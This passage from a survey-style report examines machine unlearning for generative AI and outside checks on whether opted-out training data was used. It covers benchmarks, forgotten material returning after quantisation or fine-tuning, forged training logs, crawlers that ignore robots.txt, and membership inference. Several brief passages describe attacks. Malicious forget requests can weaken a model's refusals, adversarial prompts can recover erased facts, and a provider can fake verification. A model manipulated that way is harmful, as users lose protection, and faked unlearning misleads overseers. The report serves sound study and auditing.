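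Suppression methods, which lower a text's probability or scramble the model's representations, make an output less likely but do not guarantee that the training data's influence is gone. If a law requires deleting an item from the training data, merely stopping the model from outputting it would probably not comply. Bogen and colleagues classify most unlearning methods for generative AI as suppression, including many that alter the weights.

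They also warn against using unlearning as evidence in court. A company accused of copying might retrain its model without the plaintiff's picture and show that the output still looks similar. This would not prove that the original output was independent of the picture, because other copies or adaptations may remain in the data.

Triantafillou, who co-wrote that paper, and colleagues have since offered a partial answer by separating two goals. They use "untraining" for removing the influence of the particular items in F, such as a person's data, with A(D∖F) as the target. They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, such as an artistic style. The target is then the model that would have resulted if D had contained no examples of the concept, even if the developer can supply only a few.

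On this view, untraining can succeed even if the model can still guess the phone number, because retraining would have left it with the same ability. The distinction helps researchers choose the right test, but it does not make the second goal easier to reach. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that a developer may be unable to list every example of a concept, and they leave open how many examples a method needs.

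Untraining can also be an empty remedy. The paper measures memorisation by comparing how often models get an item right with and without training on it. If the figures are 90% and 5%, the model depends heavily on the item. If they are 90% and 88%, removing the item would change almost nothing, so the correct way to untrain it is to leave the model unchanged. A developer could then truthfully tell the illustrator that it has met the technical standard for her cat drawing without changing any weights, which would hardly satisfy someone who objected to the use itself.

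A more practical defence of unlearning is that the law does not always require a developer to both remove data and suppress outputs. Bogen and colleagues accept that if the complaint is about missing consent, removing the data may be enough, even if the model can still draw inferences from other people's data. They also note that the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results without necessarily deleting the underlying information. A developer could use removal for the first duty and suppression for the second, provided it says which it has done.

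Xu and colleagues propose making such statements more precise. A developer would name the target, the systems covered and the tests, and fix the pass marks before seeing the results. Anything it could not inspect would count as unresolved. This seems the most useful response to the criticism, because it replaces the word "forgotten" with a claim that others can check. Another survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), concludes that selective forgetting is possible but current solutions are immature.

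### From a name to a forget set

All these methods assume that someone has already decided what belongs in the forget set. When a request covers a single drawing, this is mainly a matching problem. It is much harder when the request covers a person who appears in thousands of documents that other people wrote.

Suppose a retired football referee appears in 4,000 match reports and wants his information removed from a language model. The developer first has to find the reports, including those that misspell his name or call him only "the referee", and exclude any about other people with the same name. Training data is rarely organised by person, so the developer has to search all of it.

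Next, the developer must decide how much of each report to remove. Deleting whole reports would also weaken what the model knows about the players, clubs and results. Deleting only the sentences that name the referee preserves more, but the remaining text may still reveal that he sent off a particular player in a particular final. DUSK, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, tests this problem using documents with overlapping content. The model should lose information that appears only in the documents to be forgotten and keep information that other documents also contain.

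The retain set should include facts close to the target, such as other referees and the same matches. General text about cooking and history would not show whether the model has also forgotten the players. The developer should also check what the model knew about the referee before unlearning, since a model that never knew him would appear to have forgotten him.

As a shortcut, the developer can prompt the model with questions about the referee and use its answers as the forget set instead of the 4,000 reports. A method called BiForget generates its examples from the target model in this way. The examples can capture what the model has learned, including facts it combined from several reports. But this approach does not target particular documents for removal, so it would not satisfy a request to delete them.

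For the falsely accused man, a developer could put the invented story itself in the forget set and train the model to be less likely to generate it. This would be suppression, even though it changes the weights.

Developers also need to check who is making a removal request. Xu and colleagues cite research in which malicious requests caused a model to lose far more than intended, or made it less likely to refuse harmful tasks. A system that automatically accepted forget sets from the public would give attackers a way to damage the model.

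### Old versions, derivatives and downloads

Successful unlearning produces a new file of weights but doesn't change existing copies of the model. If the developer still offers an earlier version to business customers, that version retains the material. Backups retain it too, so restoring one after a fault could bring it back. The next model may also learn the material from a fresh crawl unless the developer keeps excluding it.

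Removal is harder to extend to fine-tuned derivatives. If a law firm adapted the old model to contracts, its version retains most of what the old model learned. To remove the material from that version, someone has to repeat the adaptation on the new model or run the unlearning method on the derivative. A model that another company trained on the old model's answers has its own weights, so changing the original does not affect it.

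Removal may take less computation for image models. *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023) trained a small add-on to erase a concept from the official version of Stable Diffusion, then attached it to models that others had derived from that version. The add-on erased the concept from those models too, without further training. An illustrator could in principle have one add-on made for a whole family of models, but each operator would have to install it and could later remove it.

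People who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep the old version, and publishing a corrected one can draw attention to the removal. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that comparing the weights before and after unlearning can reveal what the developer removed. The referee's request might then be easier to discover than the facts he wanted removed.

Copies also survive in the systems around a model. Some chatbots store and summarize past conversations. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted made-up secrets in this kind of memory and then deleted the original entries. In the worst case, about a fifth of the secrets still leaked because the summaries contained them. Rewriting the summaries roughly halved the leakage, and deleting everything derived from the entries ended it in the tested settings.

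Xu and colleagues distinguish everything a request covers from the part that the operator can change and inspect. If another company holds a copy, its confirmation that it received the request does not show that it removed anything.

### What developers have promised

It is unclear whether any major developer has altered a trained model because one person asked, since a company could do so without announcing it. LinkedIn's opt-out and Stability AI's use of a registry affect only later training, and OpenAI has offered blocks on outputs.

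The industry is interested in the research. Google DeepMind employees co-wrote the papers by Bogen and colleagues and by Triantafillou and colleagues, and Huawei employees co-wrote the survey by Xu and colleagues.

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before offering unlearning to the public. A promise to remove one person's data would invite thousands of similar requests, and each removal could damage the model's other abilities, which the developer would have to retest. The promise would also suggest that the weights contain personal data, which some companies would rather not concede. A filter costs less and is easier to undo, and the developer will usually replace the model soon anyway.

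Regulators have so far done little to change this calculation. The best-known penalty was Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI, but OpenAI had it overturned in court, as Xu and colleagues note.

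## How well unlearning holds up in tests

A developer that claims its model has unlearned something has to show that the material is gone, that it does not come back later, and that the model keeps related abilities. For a stream of requests, *ICCU* (2026) adds that the order in which the developer handles them should not affect the model's final behavior.

The natural test of unlearning is to compare the result with a model retrained without the forget set, but retraining is usually too expensive. For some benchmarks, researchers instead teach an existing model new material in a short round of extra training. They then repeat that round on the original model without the forget set to get a reference model. This makes the task easier than a real request, because the researchers know exactly where the model learned each fact.

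### Invented authors, news articles and famous people

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They trained models on all 200 authors and then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. To see what a model still knew, they compared the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers, adjusted for length:

```
truth ratio = average probability of wrong answers
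              / probability of the right answer, reworded
```

One invented author writes historical fiction. If a model gives that genre a probability of 0.4 and wrong genres such as romance an average of 0.1, the ratio of wrong to right is 0.25, which suggests that the model still retains the information. A statistical test compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the reference model. A p-value below 0.05 means that the two sets of ratios differ significantly.

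The easiest version of TOFU has two authors to forget and only 40 test questions, so the two sets of ratios can differ considerably before a model fails. Even so, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached the 0.05 needed to pass. With more authors to forget, some methods passed but left the model unusable. Later in 2024, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reported 0.99 for the two-author task.

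*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) is a broader comparison of eight methods, each used to remove 20 TOFU authors from a small Llama model. The overall score combines forgetting, privacy and usefulness. The reference model scored 0.58, SimNPO 0.53, RMU 0.52 and NPO 0.15. SimNPO almost matched the reference model on forgetting and usefulness, but scored 0.63 on privacy, compared with the reference model's 1.00. The researchers warn that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

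Test results also depend on the measure used. Dorna and colleagues tested 12 measures on 30 models that had learned the facts and 30 that had not. The truth ratio separated the two groups well, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ROUGE, a common measure of how far an answer's wording overlaps with the correct one, scored only 0.79. A developer that reports ROUGE alone could therefore mistake a model that has learned the facts for one that has not.

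*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real text, from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, against six criteria. The person who asks for removal wants the model to stop reproducing the text, stop answering questions about it and give no sign that it was ever in the training data. The company running the model wants it to stay useful and to cope with both large removals and repeated ones. The table shows some of the news results, with wording and answers scored by ROUGE out of 100.

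| Model | Wording of removed articles | Answers about removed articles | Privacy leakage (ideal: 0) | Answers about kept articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO with a retain term | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
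| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |

NPO with a retain term almost completely stopped the model from reproducing the articles, but the model still answered questions about them far better than the retrained model did. That might satisfy a newspaper worried about copying, but it would not satisfy a person the articles describe. Plain gradient ascent removed both the copying and the knowledge, but it also removed the model's ability to answer questions about the articles it was supposed to keep.

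*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia, whom models already know from pre-training. The unlearning method receives only a name, such as Stephen King, and no documents to forget. The benchmark has 13,131 questions about these people, more than half of them adversarial (designed to get around the unlearning), and 11,379 about closely related people and things. After unlearning, models revealed more in response to fill-in-the-blank sentences and adversarial questions than to plain questions. They also lost some of their knowledge of the related people and things, and removing several people at once could make a model collapse.

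Maini and colleagues doubt that celebrities are the right test, because it is unclear what forgetting a former president would mean. They expect removal requests to concern people who appear in only a few documents. The retired referee with 4,000 match reports falls between the two benchmarks. Neither benchmark represents the falsely accused man, whose story was never in the training data.

For image models, *UnlearnCanvas* (2024) provides pictures of many kinds of objects in many styles. It uses one classifier to recognise styles and another to recognise objects, which can show whether a model that has lost a style can still draw a cat. The benchmark also covers combinations of a style and an object, successive removals, and prompts written to bring the erased style back. It doesn't test whether a model has forgotten a particular person's face. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies similar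 stress tests to models that handle both images and text.

### What comes back

Companies often quantise a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision so that it is smaller and cheaper to run. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this can undo unlearning. With unlearning methods that also protect a model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantisation to four bits.

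The researchers attribute this to how little careful unlearning changes each weight. If it moves a weight from 0.212 to 0.209 and quantisation rounds to the nearest tenth, both versions become 0.2. Larger changes survive rounding better but do more damage to the model. The researchers' remedy was unstable.

The 83% figure does not hold for every method and measure. In the tests by Dorna and colleagues, ROUGE scores did not clearly jump after quantisation, but measures based on the probability of the answer were much less stable. The finding is still a practical problem because it doesn't depend on anyone attacking the model. A developer may test the full-precision version and then sell a compressed one that retains more of the unlearned material.

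Further training is the other common way for material to return. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 methods on TOFU. After brief training on 20 of the forgotten examples, every model recovered a substantial part of the others. Before this training, in 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, the model still scored the correct word further above its closest rival than the reference model did. The one exception had lost its general abilities.

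In many of these methods, the training signal to forget a word weakens once the word has become unlikely, while the retain term continues to counteract it, so unlearning stops too early. Yin and colleagues added a term that maintains the signal until the gap to the reference model has closed. This cut the average ROUGE score after retraining from 0.41 to 0.18. The main drawback was some loss of usefulness.

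Later training can bring back forgotten material even when the new data doesn't contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on harmless data can restore forgotten answers in language models. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reports that training image generators on unrelated concepts revived an erased one. The second paper also cites work on image classifiers in which most unlearned models regained what they had lost, while a model retrained without the data did not. This suggests the material was still in the unlearned models. A business that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore restore the referee's details without knowing that anyone had removed them.

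Good scores before further training may even be a warning sign. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that on three models, the methods that looked best at that stage let the most unlearned material return after further training. With most methods that had ruined a model, little returned, but only because the model stayed ruined.

Indirect questions cause a similar problem without any change to the weights. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), forgotten facts were often easier to recover through questions that required several steps of reasoning. A model might refuse to name the referee's home town but still use it to work out which club he grew up near.

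### One request after another

Most benchmark scores describe a single removal, but a developer would receive requests continuously. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, tested up to 300 in a row, on invented personal, copyrighted and harmful texts. Their score for forgetting compares the unlearned model's result F with the reference model's result F_ref:

```
score = max(0, 1 − |F / F_ref − 1|)
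```

If the reference model scores 0.20 on the removed texts, an unlearned model gets 0.8 whether it scores 0.24 or 0.16. Forgetting too much costs as much as forgetting too little. The same formula applies to the texts the model should keep. These are the results for Llama 3 with eight billion parameters:

| Method | Forgetting, 60 requests | Forgetting, 300 requests | Kept texts, 300 requests | General knowledge exam, 300 requests |
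|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4% |
| PISCES | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 25.6% |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 58.4% |
| ALKN | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 62.2% |
| O³ | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.63 | Not tested |
| FIT | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6% |

Gradient ascent and PISCES reduced the model to guessing on the exam, which is multiple choice with four options. FIT skips repetitive parts of requests, chooses a gentler or harsher technique for each request, and changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most. The model kept almost all its general knowledge, but its scores for forgetting and for the texts it was meant to keep fell well below the reference model's. On a larger model, FIT's forgetting score was 0.89 after both 60 and 300 requests. These are among the best results so far for long sequences of requests, though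 the same team designed both FIT and the main test.

Successive removals damage a model more than the sum of separate removals, according to *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026), which proposed ALKN and compared the two at similar levels of forgetting. After one removal, the next related removal changes the weights more. *MLUBench* (2026) found that repeated removals also degrade models that handle images and text.

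Some methods avoid part of this damage. Over four successive removals of news articles, SimNPO cut the model's score on material it should have kept by 37.1%, according to *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026). Adding a term that separates the material to forget from the material to keep reduced that drop to 3.0%, but forgetting weakened by 28.1% during the removals. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) stayed close to retraining on forgetting through five rounds of the TOFU benchmark. This is encouraging, but five rounds is a very short sequence.

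A developer could collect requests and handle them together, as *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) suggests when little of the retain set is available. The GDPR's deadlines limit how long the developer can wait. Larger batches also do more damage: MUSE found that models became less useful as the forget set grew. Even 300 requests are few compared with the thousands that a web-scale dataset might attract.

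### What a removal can reveal

Unlearning can expose the person it was meant to protect. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text from its training data than to similar new text. If unlearning goes too far, the removed text gets an unusually low probability instead. In the MUSE results, a leakage score far below zero means that the text is still more probable than new text would be, and one far above zero means that it is less probable. NPO with a retain term moved the score from far below zero to far above it, so an outsider could still tell which articles had been in the training data. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient who has records removed from a diagnostic model. Anyone who can tell that the records were once there can connect the patient with the disease.

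Comparing two versions of a model can reveal a removal, whether someone compares their weights or asks both the same question. If only the older version can answer a question about the referee, the person asking has good reason to think the referee requested removal. A developer can make the comparison less revealing by combining many removals with an ordinary update, so that the versions differ for many reasons.

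Pesch warns that removing one person's data can make other people's data easier to extract. This is hard to check with the benchmarks above, which mostly test the removed material and the model's usefulness. A developer would have to repeat its privacy tests for people who never made a request.

### Why the weights cannot settle the question

Suppose the illustrator's drawing passes every test. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that she still cannot conclude from the finished model that the developer removed it. Their argument starts from how training works. At each step, the program takes a small batch of b examples, works out how each would change the weights w, and applies the average:

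```
w_next = w − η · (1/b) · (sum of the b individual changes)
```

Here η sets the size of the step. Only the average affects the weights, and different batches can have the same average. For example, changes of 2 and 4 average 3, and so do changes of 1 and 5. A batch with the drawing and a batch without it can therefore produce the same weights, or weights so close that the difference could pass for ordinary rounding error. If this is possible at every step that used the drawing, the same finished model could have come from a dataset that never contained it.

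A definition based only on the weights would then count the model as both trained on the drawing and free of it, so the developer could claim success without changing anything. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the process, and that a developer has to show both that its procedure removes an item's effect and that it followed the procedure.

Behavioural tests are still useful despite this argument. A clean result cannot prove that the developer deleted anything, but outsiders can often use the tests to prove that unlearning failed. For example, if a chatbot recites the referee's private address after the developer promised to suppress it, the developer has broken that promise, regardless of how the weights were trained.

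Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, sorted existing verification strategies into two types and showed that a dishonest model provider could satisfy both while keeping the information it claimed to have removed. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that many strategies also require someone to alter the data before training. The illustrator cannot do that for drawings a developer copied years ago.

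### Logs, proofs and audits

One reply is to have the developer log the weights at regular points in training and the data used in between, so that an auditor can repeat some of the steps and compare the results. Thudi and colleagues found this insufficient by itself, because the developer already has the log of the original training and could replace the batches that contained the drawing with others that fit the recorded weights.

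Researchers disagree about how easily a developer could do this. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) notes that a forger has to blame any mismatch on differences in hardware and software. According to *The Measure of Deception* (2025), experiments have found that forged batches typically cause larger errors than those differences do, so a strict auditor could notice the forgery. The paper also proves that suitable replacements are rare, making up at most ε^((d−r)/2) of the possible data, where ε is the error the auditor tolerates, d is the number of dimensions of the data, and r is roughly the number of directions in which the data can change without much effect on the training step. If ε is 0.01 and d−r is 10, at most one in ten billion possible replacements would work.

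These results weaken the claim that a log proves nothing, but they don't justify full trust in logs, because a forger would search for suitable data instead of picking it at random.

Zero-knowledge proofs offer stronger assurance, because they let a developer show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, adapt proofs of training so that the developer can mask out selected examples, and add protection against forged batches. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes an earlier scheme, which proves full retraining, as impractical and lacking this protection. The main obstacle is the computation required. According to *Verifiable Unlearning on Edge* (2025), proving even moderate-scale training takes orders of magnitude more computation than proving that a model produced a given answer. Such proofs are therefore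 unrealistic for the training of a leading model.

A proof also covers only the data the developer declares, so somebody still has to search the dataset for other copies of the drawing.

The remaining option is a conventional audit, in which an outsider inspects the data, code and records under a duty of confidentiality. The auditor could make forgery much harder by fixing the random order of the data before retraining starts, so that the developer could not choose convenient batches afterwards.

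### What a regulator could accept today

The evidence supports different standards of proof for different claims. If a developer says it has removed an item's influence, a regulator could reasonably accept the claim if the developer retrained the model on a dataset that an auditor had searched for copies of the item, and the auditor used the training log to repeat steps of its own choosing. The regulator should not accept a benchmark score as proof of deletion. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) similarly argues that test results help but are not enough without a certificate that the method works.

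If the developer has only adjusted the finished weights, the regulator could treat the result as suppression and, as the CNIL does for filters, demand evidence that it works and that users cannot get around it. The regulator or an independent tester would choose the questions and set the pass marks in advance. The tests should include indirect questions and questions about facts close to the target, and use several measures. They should cover every version the developer offers, including compressed ones, and the developer should repeat them after further training or later removals. For an open-weight model, a pass is weak evidence about copies that other people train further.

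This could be enough for the falsely accused man, who mainly wants the story to stop appearing. The illustrator wants her drawings out of the model, which requires retraining it without them. An auditor involved from the start can check the dataset before the next model is trained on it.

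## Checking whether excluded data was really left out

Most people who opt out can't send an auditor to the developer, so they have to check from outside. The earliest evidence is usually a website's server log, which records every page request with the time, the visitor's network address and the name the visitor gave. A crawler that fetches robots.txt and stays away from the forbidden pages has probably complied. If it fetches those pages anyway, the site's owner has a dated record of the breach.

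### What server logs show

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied about 3.9 million requests to 36 websites, including visits from 130 bots that declared their names. They changed the rules in robots.txt and found that bots were less likely to follow stricter rules, and that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

Compliance also depends on who runs the crawler. *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, the study that surveyed artists about robots.txt, found that seven major crawlers obeyed the file, while 20 of 23 third-party crawlers never fetched it.

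The more recent *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) examines the programs that fetch a page when a chatbot user asks a question. In autumn 2026, the researchers asked AI services about pages on two of their own websites. In 99.9% of cases, Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before it requested a page. The researchers saw no such request from OpenAI's fetcher and none that they could attribute to xAI's. Their robots.txt allowed everything, so the test couldn't show whether a fetcher would obey a refusal, though one that never reads the rules cannot follow them.

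xAI's fetcher also gave the name of an ordinary web browser and sent its requests through more than a thousand networks. Chen and colleagues could recognise it only because they had put a tag in every web address they asked about. An ordinary site owner would see what looked like human visitors.

The most widely quoted figures on how often AI bots bypass robots.txt come from TollBit, which helps publishers charge bots for access and so has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt fails. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier rate. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* cites TollBit figures for the last quarter of that year of 30% overall and 42% for ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's fetcher. For the first half of 2026, PPC Land (2026) reports that roughly 15% of page-fetching agents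 on European sites reached disallowed pages. This figure covers only Europe and one type of bot, so it does not show that compliance has improved.

Most of these breaches concern retrieval. They say little about whether GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, respects a refusal.

### Copies that never appear in the log

A developer can obtain a page without visiting the site, by using a public archive such as Common Crawl. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues examined 582,281 robots.txt files and found 5,880 conflicts between a site's rules for an AI company's own bot and its rules for CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl. If a site owner blocks OpenAI's GPTBot but not CCBot, anyone who trains on the archive can still use the site's pages. They also found that FineWeb, a popular training dataset built from Common Crawl, contains pages from sites that explicitly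 restrict AI training.

Excluded content can also reach chatbots indirectly through search engines. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, set up 20 websites that showed different made-up details to each visiting bot, and then asked chatbots about the sites. Of the 18 chatbots that answered with such details, 10 repeated ones shown only to a search engine's crawler. The researchers later took half of the sites offline and blocked all bots on the other half, but 12 chatbots still returned content from both groups one or two weeks later.

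Checking website logs cannot detect the use of old datasets. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the robots.txt files of the 50 websites that contributed most to a large public collection of images and captions. When a file named an AI crawler, it disallowed that crawler from the entire site in more than 80% of cases. But the images are already in the collection, and a developer who uses an existing copy leaves no trace in the websites' current logs. The illustrator also cannot see the logs of the twenty sites that host her drawings.

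### What developers publish

Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. According to Pinsent Masons, providers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, collects and grades these summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries, along with 46 models that appear to need one but have none. Small open projects such as France's Pleias and Switzerland's Apertus earned the best grades. The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly got a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

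The template asks providers to name the main websites they crawled, but none had done so by August 2026, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most providers said they had used well-known datasets such as Common Crawl but didn't say which version. If they had, site owners could look up their pages in that version's public index.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the template for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures on the size, composition and origin of datasets. Even a perfect summary would not help the illustrator much, because the template requires only a list of the websites that supplied the most content. The summary might name a large art platform but not her drawing.

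California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate number of items, the period of collection, and whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information. It shows what kinds of material a developer used, but a developer can comply fully by stating that its data include copyrighted images from the public web. The illustrator couldn't tell from that statement whether their own images were left out.

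Courts can obtain much more evidence. In the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI, the company let the newspaper's experts search its training data on computers OpenAI controlled. In November 2024, the newspaper's lawyers reported that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of the results after more than 150 hours of searching. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, which could show how often answers reproduce articles.

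In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, evidence from the company led to a list of the pirated books, which authors could search for their own titles. The illustrator wants this kind of answer, but getting it took a class action. Before ordering a search, a court will also usually expect a claimant to give some reason to believe that the developer used her work.

### Testing the model for one work

If the developer's records are unavailable, the remaining evidence is in the model. Membership inference tests statistically whether a given item was in a model's training data. The simplest version measures the model's loss on a text, which is low when the model predicts the text well. Low loss suggests that the model was trained on the text, but some texts are easy for any model to predict, so stronger versions compare the loss with that of reference models trained without the text.

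A test for whether an item was in the training data is measured by two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of training items it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other items it flags. Researchers often combine them in a score called AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random training item above a random outside item. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that a test should be judged by its true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, which averages such as AUC hide. It suggests a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less.

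Tests of whether a text was in a large language model's training data often barely beat guessing in 2024 evaluations. The same methods had earlier reached AUCs of around 0.8, but Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that the early studies compared older texts with texts from after the model's training had ended. A test could therefore score well by noticing that a text mentioned recent events. The 2024 evaluations removed such differences.

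Hayes and colleagues then asked whether a test that used much more compute would do better. They trained over 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters and used 128 reference models for each test. Under normal training conditions, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. The test did better when training data was repeated, with the AUC rising from 0.620 to 0.744 when a small model went through half of the data twice instead of all of it once.

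*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods for detecting whether a text was in the training data of OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data are public. Two methods reached the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them is among the simplest, and compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink that text. None of the 15 methods that work without labelled examples was reliable when the training texts and the outside texts differed in other ways. Such differences changed AUCs by up to 0.42.

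The most favourable test so far comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the final part of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model's pre-training with their own documents inserted, flipping a coin to choose one from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. They used the original model as a reference, which was better than any outsider would have because it had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the insertions. For documents that the model had seen once, the AUC was 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the main test detected only 3.8% of them.

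Suppose 10,000 artists test their works, and the developer used the work of 1,000 of them. The test correctly flags 38 of the 1,000 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 9,000, so fewer than a third of its flags are correct. A refined version with a separate threshold for each type of text caught 31.4%, which would make about 78% of the flags correct. More than two thirds of the artists whose work the developer used would still get a negative result.

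Works that appear repeatedly in training are easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues detected most papers at the same false-positive rate once the model had been trained on them between four and eight times.

### Why a high score is not yet proof

To persuade a judge, the illustrator would have to show how often her test gives a positive result for models that were not trained on her work. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that she normally cannot know this, because she would need versions of the same model trained without her work, and only the developer could make them. She could measure the error rate on other people's works, but those may be more or less predictable than hers, so the rate may differ.

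Membership inference tests often flag items that closely resemble a training item but were never in the dataset. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes how a developer could exploit this in court by showing the judge a series of such mistakes. The judge might then distrust the test even if its result for the claimant's work was correct.

The paper from 2024 also offers a repair, in which the claimant makes a random choice before publication. The illustrator could do this with the captions on her website:

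1. She writes 1,000 made-up sentences of the same kind, for example captions that each credit a different invented pigment.
2. She picks one at random, publishes it next to her drawing and keeps the other 999 secret.
3. When a new model comes out, she measures its loss on all 1,000 sentences and ranks them from lowest to highest.

If the developer did not train on her caption, her random choice had no influence on the model. Each of the 1,000 sentences was then equally likely to be the published one, so the chance that the published one ranks first is

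```
p = 1 / 1,000 = 0.001
```

Its chance of landing in the top k of N candidates is k/N, so third place would give 0.003. She doesn't need a second model or any assumption about how predictable her sentences are.

The calculation is valid only if she chose the caption at random and the unused sentences stayed secret. She should therefore deposit the full list and a record of the draw with someone independent before publishing. She also has to count every test she runs. If she checks 50 models that never used her caption, the chance that at least one ranks it first is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%.

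A low p-value shows that the developer trained on the caption, either from her page or from a copy of it. However, the developer may have collected the page before she opted out, so the result does not show that it ignored her opt-out. She can rule out earlier collection by publishing a new marker after she opts out.

### Traps, collections and watermarks

A random marker gives the test a fixed false-positive rate, but it does not strengthen the trace left in the model. A caption that the model saw once in training might still rank 400th. Copyright traps repeat a marker many times to leave a stronger trace. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) hid made-up sequences in books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They could not detect medium-length sequences repeated 100 times, but they detected sequences of about 75 words repeated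 1,000 times with an AUC of 0.75.

A thousand copies of a nonsense paragraph would be awkward on a portfolio site, even if the site's code hid them from readers. Developers also routinely remove duplicate text before training, which would delete the trap but could leave the rest of the page in the training data.

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many works to test whether a developer trained on a whole collection. In the OLMo experiment, 13 pairs of documents were enough to detect training in 80% of cases, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test needed 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier public version of the model, a more realistic setup. To run a comparable test, the illustrator would have to make two similar drawings each time, publish one at random and never show the other to anyone. Comparing finished drawings with rejected sketches would not work, because they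 differ in quality.

An artist can watermark an image by slightly changing its pixels in a secret random pattern, then later look for the pattern's effect on the model. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) detected this effect in image classifiers with a p-value below 0.0001 after marking only 1% of the training images. But 1% of a dataset of 5 billion images is 50 million, more than any illustrator could draw.

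| Method | What the artist does before publication | What the test needs later | Main obstacle for one artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marker | Publishes one of many candidate sentences | The model's probabilities for all the candidates | A single appearance may leave too weak a trace |
| Copyright trap | Repeats a long made-up passage hundreds of times | The same | Developers remove duplicates |
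| Dataset inference | Holds back a similar work for each one she publishes | The model's probabilities and a close reference model | She gives up half of her work |
| Image watermark | Alters every picture with a secret pattern | Access to the model or many of its outputs | Her pictures are a tiny share of the data |

The first three methods need the probabilities that a model assigns to particular words. Anyone can compute these for an open-weight model, but companies that offer a model only through a chatbot usually don't reveal them. Watermarks are more practical for a stock agency than for one artist. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes generated pictures with Getty Images' visible watermark, which was strong evidence that Getty's photographs had been in the training data, although Getty hadn't added the watermark for that purpose.

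### When a model recites the work

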